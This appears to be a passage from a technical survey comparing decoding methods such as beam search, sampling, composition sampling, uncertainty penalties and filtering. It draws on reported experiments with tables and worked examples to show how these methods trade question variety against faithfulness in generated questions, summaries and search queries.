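In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that this problem doesn't shrink with model size. They counted an error as self-consistent if greedy decoding and all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. On science questions without a source, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

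The temperature of 0.5 in this experiment made the samples more likely to agree. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer a probability of 0.82 and the right one 0.18. At a temperature of 0.5, all 15 samples would be wrong about half the time, compared with 5% at a temperature of 1. Some of the self-consistent errors would therefore have been exposed by disagreement between samples at a higher temperature.

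Sampling from a different model may reveal more errors than sampling again from the same one. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### Larger models and familiar associations

Larger models also choose familiar answers over supported ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models had to decide which of two similar scientists matched a description. Given only the scientists' names, they chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight set-ups.

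Fame alone doesn't explain the mistakes, because every set-up made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as a link between a person and an award, cause the mistakes.

The profiles result is encouraging for question generation, where the model always has the passage. But models can still err when the prompt contains the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the usual answer conflicts with a stated detail, and the models got 3.6% to 36.4% of them wrong. An example of such a question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice for such a short distance, even though the car has to get there. A similar mistake in question generation would be to ask how many people died in a flood that the passage never calls deadly.

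## Training and search experiments: whether varied questions are more useful

Some experiments measure how useful generated questions are, rather than checking them for errors. Most train a question-answering model on the generated questions and test it on questions that people wrote. Others add the questions to a search index and check whether search improves. Sampling often does somewhat better than beam search in both kinds of experiment, apparently because its questions are more varied. But a set of questions can be useful for training or search even if many of them contain unsupported premises.

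### One question for each answer

Sultan and colleagues ran the clearest of these experiments in 2020. They built eight question generators by training RoBERTa models of two sizes (125 million and 355 million parameters) on 5%, 20%, 50% or 100% of about 76,000 human-written questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

People had marked about 18,000 further answers in passages. For each answer, every generator produced one question by beam search with a beam size of 5 and one by nucleus sampling at each of four values of p. Sultan and colleagues trained a separate question-answering model on each resulting set of questions and tested it on about 12,000 human questions. The table gives the larger generator's results as F1, which here means the word overlap between the question-answering model's answers and the correct ones.

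| Share of training data | Beam search | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.1 | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| 50% | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| 100% | 84.5 | 84.9 | 86.1 |

With all the training data, sampling at p = 0.95 beats beam search by 1.6 points. At p = 0.1, sampling almost always had only one candidate token, so that column is practically greedy decoding. Dropping the search therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.6 points, and randomness for the other 1.2. In the Wikipedia experiment by Massarelli and colleagues, by contrast, the search accounted for nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

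With 5% of the data, the gain disappears for the larger generator and is only half a point for the smaller one. A poorly trained generator probably makes so many mistakes under sampling that variety can't make up for them. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher p makes incorrect questions more likely, but they don't count how many occur.

They also tested four of the generators on NewsQA, a collection of questions about CNN articles, without training them on news. With the larger, fully trained generator, F1 rose from 60.6 with beam search to 63.8 with sampling at p = 0.95. When the same model was trained on only 20% of the SQuAD data, F1 rose from 60.4 to 60.6.

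Since each answer had only one question, the useful variety was between passages. Sampling five questions per answer raised F1 on SQuAD by just 0.3 points, to 86.4.

Beam search did better on the usual automatic scores, although sampling was the better method for this purpose. BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap with the human question for the same answer, was 41.6 with beam search and 34.4 with sampling. Beam search had the best BLEU-1 score for all eight generators.

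Sultan and colleagues propose a replacement score that combines the average probability the model assigns to each next word of the human-written question with how often, on average, that word is among the candidates for sampling. This score ranked the methods in almost the same order as the training results did. But it doesn't compare the generated question with the passage, so it can't detect unsupported content.

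### Several pairs for each passage

Shakeri and colleagues' system also generates the answers, so sampling can change what the questions are about. They generated question-answer pairs for Wikipedia passages, trained a small question-answering model on the pairs, and tested it on 12,836 real Google searches from the Natural Questions collection. Their sampling method combined top-k sampling (k = 20) with top-p sampling (p = 0.95). The table shows exact match, the percentage of the model's answers that are identical to a correct one.

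| Training data | Beam search, 5 pairs per passage | Sampling, 5 pairs | Sampling, 5 pairs chosen from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs only | 49.73 | 52.20 | 52.64 |
| Generated pairs plus SQuAD | 49.95 | 49.68 | 52.03 |

With generated pairs alone, sampling leads beam search by about 2.5 points. With the human-written SQuAD questions added, the two are effectively tied. Beam search leads by 0.27 points, or about 35 searches, while sampling leads by 0.39 points on F1.

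The human questions may already supply the variety that beam search lacks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding them also lowered the score for sampling from 52.20 to 49.68. SQuAD questions differ in style from Google searches, which may have contributed to the drop.

Sampling scores higher in both rows when the program draws ten pairs and keeps the five whose answers have the highest probability under the model. With 20 draws, exact match falls to 51.08 without SQuAD and 51.87 with it. Shakeri and colleagues suggest that the top five of so many pairs are too similar. If so, selecting strictly by probability reintroduces the main weakness of beam search.

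Li, Li and Shi (2022), in *Consecutive Question Generation via Dynamic Multitask Learning*, also found little difference between beam search (beam size 4) and sampling (k = 50, p = 0.95) when they mixed generated and human questions. On CoQA, a collection of conversations about short texts, F1 was 81.60 for beam search and 81.98 for sampling. On SQuAD, the scores were 85.51 and 85.59, respectively.

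### An experiment with little difference

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues tried thirteen decoding settings with one BART generator. With each setting, they generated a question for each of the same 87,598 human-marked answers. They then tested question-answering models trained on these questions on SQuAD and on three collections of adversarial questions, which people had written to defeat existing models.

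The reported variation between settings was minimal. On SQuAD, F1 was 83.2 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.75, the best setting overall, and 83.0 for beam search with a beam size of 5. Sampling scored 2.3 and 1.8 points higher than beam search on two of the three adversarial tests and 0.2 points lower on the third.

Their results also roughly indicate how much such scores vary by chance. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with p = 0.1 should produce almost the same questions, yet their F1 scores differ by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on the four tests. A lead of a point or less therefore means little here, and even the two larger leads are weak evidence.

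The result doesn't contradict Sultan and colleagues, whose largest gains came at p = 0.95. Bartolo and colleagues tested values of p only up to 0.75 and did not test top-k sampling.

They chose beam search for the rest of their work because it was about twice as efficient with the same computing resources. Sultan and colleagues, however, describe nucleus sampling as faster. Which method is faster probably depends on the software, the beam size and the number of questions needed.

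### Sampled pairs still overlap

Sampling makes questions only slightly less repetitive. In *Explicit over Implict* [sic], Yadav, Kwon and colleagues (2024) generated five QA pairs for each SQuAD passage and measured how many words the pairs had in common. They also divided each passage into five sections and counted how many contained an answer. They then trained question-answering models on pairs from BART and from LLaMA-7B.

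| Method | Word overlap between pairs | Sections covered | F1, pairs from BART | F1, pairs from LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 63.1% | 36.8% | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 57.4% | 57.2% | 77.2 | 83.5 |
| Nucleus sampling with k = 30 | 59.9% | 58.6% | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Prompts that name a question word | 30.7% | 60.4% | 79.6 | 84.5 |
| Prompts that name a section | 36.1% | 77.6% | 81.5 | 84.3 |

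(The paper also calls the first method "greedy beam search", which would explain how it produced five different pairs.)

Sampling spreads the answers over nearly three of the five sections instead of fewer than two. But the pairs still share more than half their words, and the training scores barely change. Adding a top-k limit to nucleus sampling slightly increases the overlap.

Telling the model what to ask about worked better than either form of sampling. With BART, a prompt such as "Generate a QA pair from position 2" raised F1 by more than four points, but the gain with LLaMA-7B was less than one point.

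Such prompts can also produce bad questions. One passage describes sea creatures called ctenophores, some of which can flick out the side branches of their tentacles in 40 to 60 milliseconds. When prompted for a type of question outside the usual ones, the model generated a question about how long the tentacles "last", with 40 to 60 milliseconds as the answer. The training scores for prompted questions are higher even though the data include pairs like this.

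### Questions added to a search index

Search engines that match exact words can miss a relevant passage when the searcher uses different words from its author. Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*, addressed this with a program called doc2query. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads a passage and generates searches that the passage might answer.
2. The program appends these searches to the passage.
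3. An ordinary search engine indexes the longer text.

They tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages and real Bing searches. Each search scores 100 points if the first relevant passage ranks first, 50 if it ranks second, 33 if it ranks third, and so on, with no points beyond tenth place. Generating ten searches per passage with top-k sampling raised the average score from 18.4 to 21.5.

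They also compared top-k sampling with beam search. Sampling was slightly better at every number of searches they tried, though they show the results only in a chart. The score peaked at ten searches per passage. They suspect that fewer provide too little variety and that more add noise. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) likewise attributes the choice of top-k sampling to its greater diversity, which increases with k.

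In *From doc2query to docTTTTTquery*, Nogueira and Lin (2019) replaced the model with T5, which is pretrained, and again found top-k sampling with k = 10 more effective than beam search, though they gave no scores for beam search. This time the score kept rising beyond ten searches, from 26.5 with ten to 27.7 with 40 and 27.8 with 80. Both versions used top-k sampling, so the noise that limited the first seems to have come largely from its weaker model.

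Doc2query works partly because it adds words that are missing from the passage. Nogueira and colleagues found that 31% of the generated words, not counting very common ones such as "the", did not occur in the passage. Adding only the new words raised the score from 18.4 to 18.8, adding only the copied words raised it to 19.7, and adding both raised it to 21.5.

A word that doesn't appear in the passage can still be supported by it. For a passage on temperatures and rainfall in Washington, the model generated "weather in washington dc", although the passage doesn't contain the word "weather".

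Conversely, a generated search can contain a claim the passage doesn't support even if all its words come from the passage. Another passage describes the Delaware River flowing through Philadelphia into Delaware Bay, and the model generated "what river flows through delaware". The passage doesn't place the river in the state of Delaware, but somebody who typed this search would probably still want to read the passage. Searchers never see the generated text, so a false premise does harm only if it brings up the passage for the wrong search.

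### Settings matter less in recent experiments

In *BARE* (2025), Zhu, Asawa and colleagues generated training data with much larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their tasks included QA pairs about Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts. They found that changing the temperature of instruction-trained models made no meaningful difference to how useful the data were. However, they tested the two QA tasks on only 100 questions each, so they could have missed an effect of several points.

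The choice of model affected variety more. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, produced more varied text than its instruction-trained version, even at a lower temperature. For school mathematics problems, the average similarity between two outputs was 0.31 for the base model and 0.42 for the instruction-trained one.

The base model also made more mistakes, so Zhu and colleagues had an instruction-trained model correct each output. Without any of this training, a small model solved 21.8% of a set of test problems. It solved 29.8% after training on the corrected problems and 22.4% after training on uncorrected base-model problems. Training on problems from the instruction-trained model alone, which were the least varied, lowered its score to 17.8%. Variety and correction both helped, which suggests that errors do make training data less useful.

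Other work from 2025 also found no consistent benefit from more randomness, though not with QA pairs:

- *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) used generated text to train general language models. The average improvement was 3.5% with k = 50, 2.5% with k = 100 and 3.7% with k = 200.
- *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) generated examples for training a program that assesses students' written responses. Of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1, the best was 0.5, but even its improvement over using no generated examples was probably not statistically significant.

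Another approach is to randomise a question's content instead of its wording. *KCS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that require facts from several sentences. It uses nucleus sampling to pick the sentences, and a second model turns them into a question. Every sampled sentence comes from the source, so this step can't introduce a name that the source lacks, but it can pick sentences that don't belong together, which Wang and colleagues warn may lead to inconsistent questions. They report that the added questions improved question-answering models on both of their test collections.

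### Why useful questions can be unfaithful

A higher training score doesn't show that the questions are more faithful, partly because the score depends only on answers. Both Sultan et al. and Bartolo et al. started from answers that people had marked in the passage. A model trained on the question about which "mad scientist" received birthday letters still learns the correct answer, "Tesla". The passage doesn't call him mad, but this unsupported premise doesn't lower the score.

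Wrong answers in the training data do matter, but they can do less harm when they are wrong in different ways. Suppose 30% of the training pairs for one kind of question have wrong answers, and the errors vary widely. The right kind of answer is still by far the most common, so the model learns it. If 60% of the pairs had the same kind of wrong answer, the model would learn the error. Sampling's errors should vary more than those of beam search, which could explain why sampling gives better results despite making more errors, but none of these experiments counted the errors under both methods.

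The results of Shakeri and colleagues show that training on generated pairs that contain errors can raise scores on one test and lower them on another. Half of the answer-first pairs they printed for the cantaloupe story were wrong. A model trained on unfiltered answer-first pairs still scored 46.9 on the Google searches, compared with 44.7 for a model trained only on human SQuAD questions. On news articles, however, it scored 36.2, compared with 39.5 for the SQuAD model.

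Varied wording also helps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. People phrase questions in many ways, and a model trained on one standard phrasing has more trouble with the others.

Bartolo and colleagues give an example where the less accurate questions were more useful. They checked 30 questions from each of several generators by hand. Three questions from a generator trained on SQuAD didn't fit their target answers, compared with nine from a generator trained on adversarial questions. One question from the second generator was "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", but in the passage Simm plays a different character, the Master.

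Yet on one adversarial test, a model trained on the second generator's questions scored 43.8, compared with 32.3 for the first, probably because the second generator's questions resembled the test questions. On SQuAD itself, the first generator's questions led to the higher score, 82.6 compared with 80.4. The samples of 30 are too small to establish exact error rates, but a generator with more visible errors clearly can produce better training data.

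### Uses where errors cost more

Some errors are acceptable in exchange for variety when a program learns from thousands of questions at once, but each error can do harm when people read the questions one at a time.

In an exam, a single false premise can confuse every student. If 2% of the generated questions are faulty, an unchecked exam of 20 questions has a 33% chance of including at least one. At 5%, the chance is 64%.

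A developer could cover a whole text without sampling by picking several answers from different parts of the passage and generating one high-probability question for each. Sampling is reasonable for a teacher who reads every question before using it, because a bad question then wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

Unsupported content is a bigger problem in reference pages and lists of frequently asked questions, since readers may treat the question itself as information. On a health page, for example, readers could believe the unsupported claim about the age of the people who died of listeria.

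Test sets for question-answering systems need both accuracy and variety. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores only 95%, and a system that makes the same mistakes as the generator can score higher. But if most of the questions are stock questions from beam search, the test gives little evidence of how a system handles other questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their method, unchanged, could generate test sets. Their training results don't establish this, because a model can learn from data with some wrong answers, while every wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of a system that answers correctly.

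## Tests of remedies: combined decoding methods and filters

A developer who wants varied and accurate questions can combine top-k sampling with beam search, or generate many candidates and discard the bad ones. Tests of these methods also help to locate the cause of errors. For example, if text becomes more accurate when only the start of each sentence is random, then random choices later in the sentence were causing errors.

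### Sampling only the start of a sentence

Massarelli and colleagues invented delayed beam search, which samples the first few tokens of each sentence and completes the sentence with beam search. Their best setting sampled one token from the 100 most probable, then used a beam size of 6.

In the human checks, 25.0% of the resulting sentences were repetitions, more than with top-k sampling but fewer than with beam search. Wikipedia supported 50.2% of the checkable sentences, also between the two methods. But 23.3% of all sentences were both distinct and supported, more than the 20.1% that either method reached alone. By the same rough estimate as before, a five-sentence text contained about 1.2 distinct true statements, compared with 1.0 for beam search, and 1.1 distinct false ones, about twice beam search's 0.5.

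Some of that loss may only reflect less copying of the prompt. Copying the prompt counts as making a true statement, and a random first word makes copying less likely.

An automatic test with a smaller model shows the effect of a random first token more clearly. The last column is a score for word overlap with the relevant Wikipedia page.

| Method | Distinct sentences out of five | Overlap score |
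|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam size 6 | 2.2 | 510 |
| First token sampled with k = 100, then beam size 6 | 4.2 | 400 |
| Every token sampled with k = 100 | 5.0 | 203 |

Sampling only the first token of each sentence provides most of the variety of full sampling and reduces overlap by about a third as much. Making that token more random hardly changes the overlap. When Massarelli and colleagues raised k for the first token from 5 to 1,000, the overlap score fell only from 402 to 397. Overlap doesn't prove that a sentence is true, but the result fits the theory that sampling causes most errors in names, dates and numbers, which rarely come first.

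In the bridge example, delayed beam search would draw the question's first word at random and choose the year by search, which removes the 28% risk of a wrong year. It helps less in the flood example. If the supported questions all begin with "When" and the stock question begins with "How", beam search with B = 2 always returns the stock question. Delayed beam search still returns it 40% of the time, because once "How" is drawn, the question will be about deaths.

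Lee and colleagues, who found more invented names under nucleus sampling than under greedy decoding, reduce the randomness gradually instead. Their factual-nucleus sampling lowers the threshold p as a sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, λ is a number below 1, and ω is a minimum that keeps some variety. The count restarts with each sentence. They reason that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, while later words have to fit what the sentence already claims. In their tests on open-ended generation, the method produced more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling.

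With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 at the first token and 0.43 at the eighth. The year is the eighth token of "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1932", and 1932 has a probability of 0.70, so it is the only candidate. But if the question began "In 1932, who designed", the year would be the second token. The threshold there is 0.81, which lets in four wrong years and leaves a 15% risk of choosing one of them. Position is only a rough guide to where the facts are, and questions often have a date or name near the start. The method doesn't help with the flood question if the first word decides the rest, because sampling is most random at the first word.

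### Sampling a plan

Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022), in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, use composition sampling, which randomises what a text is about but not how the model words it. Their 568-million-parameter model first uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 to list the names and other entities it will mention, then writes the text by beam search.

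One of their examples is a sentence about Anna Pavlovna of Russia, who married King William II of the Netherlands. The sampled list had her name right. When the model also sampled the sentence, it called her "Anna Petrovna", but when it wrote the sentence by beam search from the same list, it kept "Anna Pavlovna". The wrong name must therefore have come from the random draws in the second stage.

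Annotators rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 articles from each of two news collections on a scale from 1 to 4. Narayan and colleagues picked articles whose human-written summaries mention things the article doesn't, so errors should be more common than usual. Annotators also rated how much the XSum summaries of the same article differed from each other. In the rows marked "source entities only", the program removes entities that are not in the article from its list of entities before writing the summary.

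| Method | Faithfulness, XSum | Faithfulness, CNN/Daily Mail | Diversity, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.63 | 3.74 | – |
| Nucleus sampling | 2.11 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Composition sampling | 2.37 | 3.45 | 2.73 |
| Composition sampling, source entities only | 2.75 | 3.89 | 2.25 |
| Beam search, source entities only | 2.78 | 3.94 | – |

Randomly sampling the list of entities instead of the words of the summary recovers about half of the faithfulness lost with nucleus sampling. Deleting unsupported entities as well more than recovers the rest, but it also makes the summaries more alike. On XSum, five samples then contain only 3.5 different summaries on average.

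In one football story, only the entity filter stopped the model from inventing a player's first name. The article gives just his surname, Leahy. Five sampled lists gave him five different first names (Rory, Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg), and beam search copied each one into a summary. Ordinary beam search produced "Liam Leahy", and a second model without a planning stage produced "Paddy Leahy". The human-written summary uses his real first name, Luke, which isn't in the article either. A model trained on such summaries learns to supply a first name even when the article doesn't give one.

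The filter can't detect a false connection between names in the source. One article describes the Lib Dem leader Nick Clegg and his wife inviting cameras into their kitchen, and separately mentions David Cameron's country kitchen. In one filtered summary, Cameron invites cameras into the "Lib Dem leader's country kitchen".

### The same method on questions

Narayan and colleagues also generated questions for SQuAD passages with marked answers. They measured overlap with the human-written question (BLEU) and similarity among the five sampled questions.

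| Method | BLEU, first question | BLEU, best of five | Similarity among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 21.0 | – | – |
| Nucleus sampling | 10.6 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Composition sampling | 17.2 | 27.0 | 61.7 |
| Composition sampling, source entities only | 18.8 | 26.6 | 74.9 |

Composition sampling scores much closer to beam search than nucleus sampling does, but its five questions share most of their wording. A passage with a fixed answer leaves few entities to choose from. Nobody checked these questions for unsupported content, and a question can differ from the human one without being wrong. The paper also lists a BLEU score of 11.5 for top-k sampling, but that figure comes from earlier work with a different model.

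The printed example is more informative about errors. The passage defines the Premier of Victoria as the leader of the party or coalition with the most seats in the Legislative Assembly, and the target answer is "most seats". Beam search with the non-planning model produced "How many seats does the Premier of Victoria have in the Legislative Assembly?", which treats the party's seats as the Premier's own. Nucleus sampling produced nonsense such as "how is the Premier of Victoria Geometry of the Legislative Assembly?"

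One of the five questions from composition sampling was accurate but clumsy. It asked what the leader's party or coalition has in the Assembly. Another asked what the Premier has "in his political party or coalition", which doesn't fit the answer. Sampling a plan therefore produced a supported question, which beam search had not, but a developer would still have to pick it out.

### A search that avoids uncertainty

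Beam search can also take uncertainty into account directly. Xiao and Wang changed the score by which it ranks partial texts to

log P(y | s) – λ u(y | s)

where *u* measures how uncertain the model was while producing the text *y*, and λ sets the size of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the λ of factual-nucleus sampling).

Plain entropy is a poor choice for *u* because it also penalises harmless uncertainty about wording. Xiao and Wang therefore trained five copies of each model and measured how much their predictions differed. They did this by calculating the entropy of the copies' averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions.

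Suppose three copies each give a probability of 0.98 to a different year and 0.01 to each of the other two. The averaged prediction gives each year a probability of one third and has an entropy of 1.10, while each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.11. The penalty is the difference, 0.99, which is large. If all three copies split their probability evenly among the three years, both entropies are 1.10 and there is no penalty.

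In captions from one image-captioning model, 5.5% of the objects mentioned were not in the image. The strongest penalty on disagreement lowered this share to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned 11% fewer objects overall. The published counts imply that the search removed about 170 absent objects and 670 real ones, or about four real objects for each absent one.

Penalising the average entropy of the copies was far worse. At the highest setting, 28.4% of captions were generic, such as a statement that there was no image to describe. A search that avoids all uncertainty produces stock text because a model's predictions are least uncertain for text it can generate without using the source.

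Xiao and Wang also tested the disagreement penalty on sentences that describe Wikipedia tables. With a moderate penalty, annotators judged 84% of sentences faithful, compared with 79% without it, but the share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 83%. When they doubled the penalty, faithfulness dropped to 80% and fluency to 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so the gain in faithfulness could be due to chance.

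The penalty can steer beam search away from details the model is unsure of, but it does not check whether those details are correct. In one example, ordinary beam search generated a sentence saying that Janet Gaynor won an Academy Award "for his performance in janet gaynor". With the penalty, the sentence ended after the award. In another example, the larger penalty removed a correct reference to the 2008 Olympics.

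### Choosing the most certain sample

Another approach is to sample several complete texts and keep the one the model is most certain of. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tried this on conversations in which the model had to base its reply on a short text. (They are not the Wan and colleagues who compared decoding methods for news summaries.) They sampled five replies and ranked them in one of two ways:

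- by probability, using the average log-probability per token
- by agreement, using a separate model to estimate how well each reply and the others support one another

The table gives the percentage of replies that an automatic classifier judged faithful on FaithDial, the collection of conversations used to train the models. Top-k sampling used k = 50, and beam search used a beam size of 5.

| Model | Beam search | Top-k sampling | Most probable of five samples | Most agreed of five samples |
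|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 66.0 | 83.4 | 95.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT2-medium | 71.6 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 92.6 |
| OpenLlama-3B | 68.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| T5-base | 99.3 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 80.2 |

Ranking by probability removes about three quarters of GPT2-small's unfaithful replies. In one example, the source text calls Eugen Sandow the first modern bodybuilder in the West. An ordinary sample contained a question about the other speaker's diet, with the unsupported premise that the speaker was that bodybuilder. Premises of this kind matter for question generation. The top-ranked reply attributed the title to Sandow.

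For three of the four models, beam search was much less faithful than top-k sampling, the reverse of what Shuster and colleagues found on similar conversations. But picking the most probable of several samples improved faithfulness, so beam search's preference for probable replies can't fully explain its lower faithfulness.

The beam search program may be part of the explanation. Wan and colleagues wrote their own, and GPT2-small's score rose from 66.0 to 73.9 when they re-ranked the program's five finished replies by average log-probability. This step would have changed nothing if the program had already divided its scores by length, so the program may have favoured short replies. But T5-base scored 99.3 with the same program, so any such flaw did not affect all models equally.

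Top-k sampling lost its advantage on CMU-DoG, a collection of conversations the models had not trained on. Beam search beat plain top-k sampling there for all four models, scoring 43.2% against 32.1% with GPT2-small. Ranking by probability raised the sampling score to 46.3%, so more than half of the replies were still unfaithful. On a third collection, ranking raised the score only from 12.4% to 16.5%. As in the translation experiments, a model's certainty is less useful when the text is unfamiliar.

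Wan and colleagues also tested Xiao and Wang's penalty with GPT2-small and found almost no effect. Faithfulness fell by one point on FaithDial and rose by about half a point on one of the other two collections and about one point on the other. However, they set λ to 0.2, while the smallest value Xiao and Wang had used for disagreement between copies was 10, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

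### Filters that answer the question

A filter can be stricter than a ranking because it can reject every candidate. Round-trip filtering keeps a QA pair only if a separate model, given the question and the source, returns the same answer. It should reject the death toll of "14" that passed a string check, since a competent model would answer "Fifteen". But it can miss an unsupported premise. A model that has to pick an answer from the cantaloupe story may well name Jensen Farms as the party in custody, because no other answer fits better.

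Round-trip filtering requires running a second model on every question. Shakeri and colleagues proposed a cheaper filter that uses a probability the generator has already calculated. For a question *q* about source *s*, the score is the sum of the answer's log-probabilities:

Σ log P(aᵢ | s, q), summed over the tokens of the answer

Shakeri and colleagues leave the question's probability out of the score because questions are usually longer than answers and would dominate the total, and because they wanted the score to resemble what a question-answering model does. Only their answer-first version uses the probabilities of both the question and the answer, because it generates the answer before the question.

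They kept the five best of ten pairs for each passage and trained question-answering models on the result. With the two-step version, the exact-match score on Google searches was 47.1 without a filter, 52.6 with answer-likelihood filtering and 53.1 with round-trip filtering. Round-trip filtering also scored higher on news questions (45.0 to 44.0), while answer likelihood scored higher on questions about film plots (29.9 to 29.5) and biomedical abstracts (46.7 to 45.0).

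The improvement on Google searches is unusual, as a comparison of all three versions shows.

| Version | Google searches, no filter | Google searches, answer likelihood | Biomedical, no filter | Biomedical, answer likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 46.9 | 47.8 | 41.5 | 39.5 |
| Question-first | 50.7 | 49.8 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Two-step | 47.1 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 46.7 |

Filtering lowers the score in four of the six comparisons. (The paper gives two values for the last cell; the one here matches its main results.) The filter halves the training data, so a small drop doesn't mean it removed the wrong pairs. Since these are training scores, they don't measure how many unsupported questions the filter removed.

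Shakeri and colleagues also compared the two filters directly. On average, pairs with higher answer likelihood did better on the round-trip test, but the relationship was noisy. A likelihood threshold strict enough to leave only pairs with perfect round-trip agreement would discard the vast majority of the data and still admit the question "What team is Tampa Bay's home arena?", whose answer had a probability of 99.5%.

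### Fewer but better search queries

In *Doc2Query--*, Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald (2023) filtered the searches that Nogueira and Lin's model had generated for MS MARCO passages. The minus signs in the name stand for the searches they removed.

One passage describes barley as one of the first cultivated grains, a staple in Tibet and a common food of peasants in medieval Europe. The model generated the query "where was barley first grown and eaten", which the passage doesn't answer. Gospodinov and colleagues rated it 1 out of 3 for relevance and rated "where is barley grown" 2. They call queries that the passage can't answer hallucinations, but this one isn't unsupported content in the narrower sense, because it contains no invented entity and its only assumption, that people first grew barley somewhere, is harmless.

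The filter works in three steps:

1. A separate model, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search, scores each of the 80 searches generated for each passage.
2. The program ranks the searches for all 8.8 million passages together and keeps the top 30%.
3. It appends the remaining searches to their passages and builds the index as before.

Filtering raised the retrieval score from 27.9 to 32.3 on the 100-point scale used earlier. It also shrank the index by a third and made searches 23% faster. On a separate set of searches not used to choose the settings, the score rose from 26.7 to 31.6.

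This changes how to read the earlier finding that retrieval improves with more sampled searches per passage. More samples add both useful and useless searches, and a good filter can keep the useful ones. With a filter, five searches per passage were enough to match 31 unfiltered ones, with about a third of the computation. Gospodinov and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best retrieval, so the 70% of sampled searches that the filter removed included some that were accurate but not useful enough.

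### Why one probability worked and another failed

Gospodinov and colleagues also tried filtering with the generator's own probabilities and found it ineffective, though they give no figures. Filtering by answer likelihood, which is also a generator's probability, helped Shakeri and colleagues, at least on Google searches. The results probably differ because the two probabilities measure different things.

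Doc2query generates a search query but no answer, so the query's probability only indicates how likely people are to type it after reading such a passage. People might naturally ask "Where does barley originate" whether or not the passage has the answer. Answer likelihood measures how much probability the model assigns to one answer to a finished question. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model is more likely to divide its probability between several bad ones.

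In the flood example, suppose the passage contains several numbers but no death toll, so the best answer to the stock question has a probability of only 0.30, while the correct date has 0.95.

| Filter ranks by | Question about deaths | Question about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the question | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Both multiplied | 0.12 | 0.14 |

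The unsupported question scores higher on question probability, clearly lower on answer probability, and only slightly lower on the product of the two. A filter based on question probability would therefore make the same mistake as beam search in this example.

Shakeri and colleagues' filter ranks the ten pairs from one passage against each other, whereas Gospodinov and colleagues' filter ranks searches from all passages together. If a passage allows many different searches, even a good one has a low probability, which puts it at a disadvantage in a joint ranking.

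Wan and colleagues ranked replies by the probability of the generated text itself, but their results don't contradict this explanation. A reply that restates its source is probable because the source contains the same facts. A question asks for a fact instead of stating it, so it can be probable even when nothing in the source supports an answer.

### Agreement between candidates

A developer can also compare candidates with each other. Malon and Zhu (2024) do this one sentence at a time in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*. Their program samples several versions of the next sentence, counts how many of the other versions contain each word, and keeps the sentence with the highest average count per word. It adds that sentence to the response before sampling the one after it. In the bridge example, most samples would contain 1932 and the rest would be split among nine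 wrong years, so the program would normally choose a sentence with the correct year.

They tested the method on summaries of news articles by Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Annotators checked the Llama 2 summaries of 50 articles in total. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found unsupported additions in 4.6% of the sentences chosen by agreement, compared with 8.5% for beam search. On XSum, the figures were 6.1% and 7.7%. When the program instead chose sentences by agreement from complete summaries it had sampled separately, the rates were 12.1% on CNN/Daily Mail and 9.1% on XSum, both higher than for beam search. A sentence that fits one draft may contradict or repeat what the program has taken from another.

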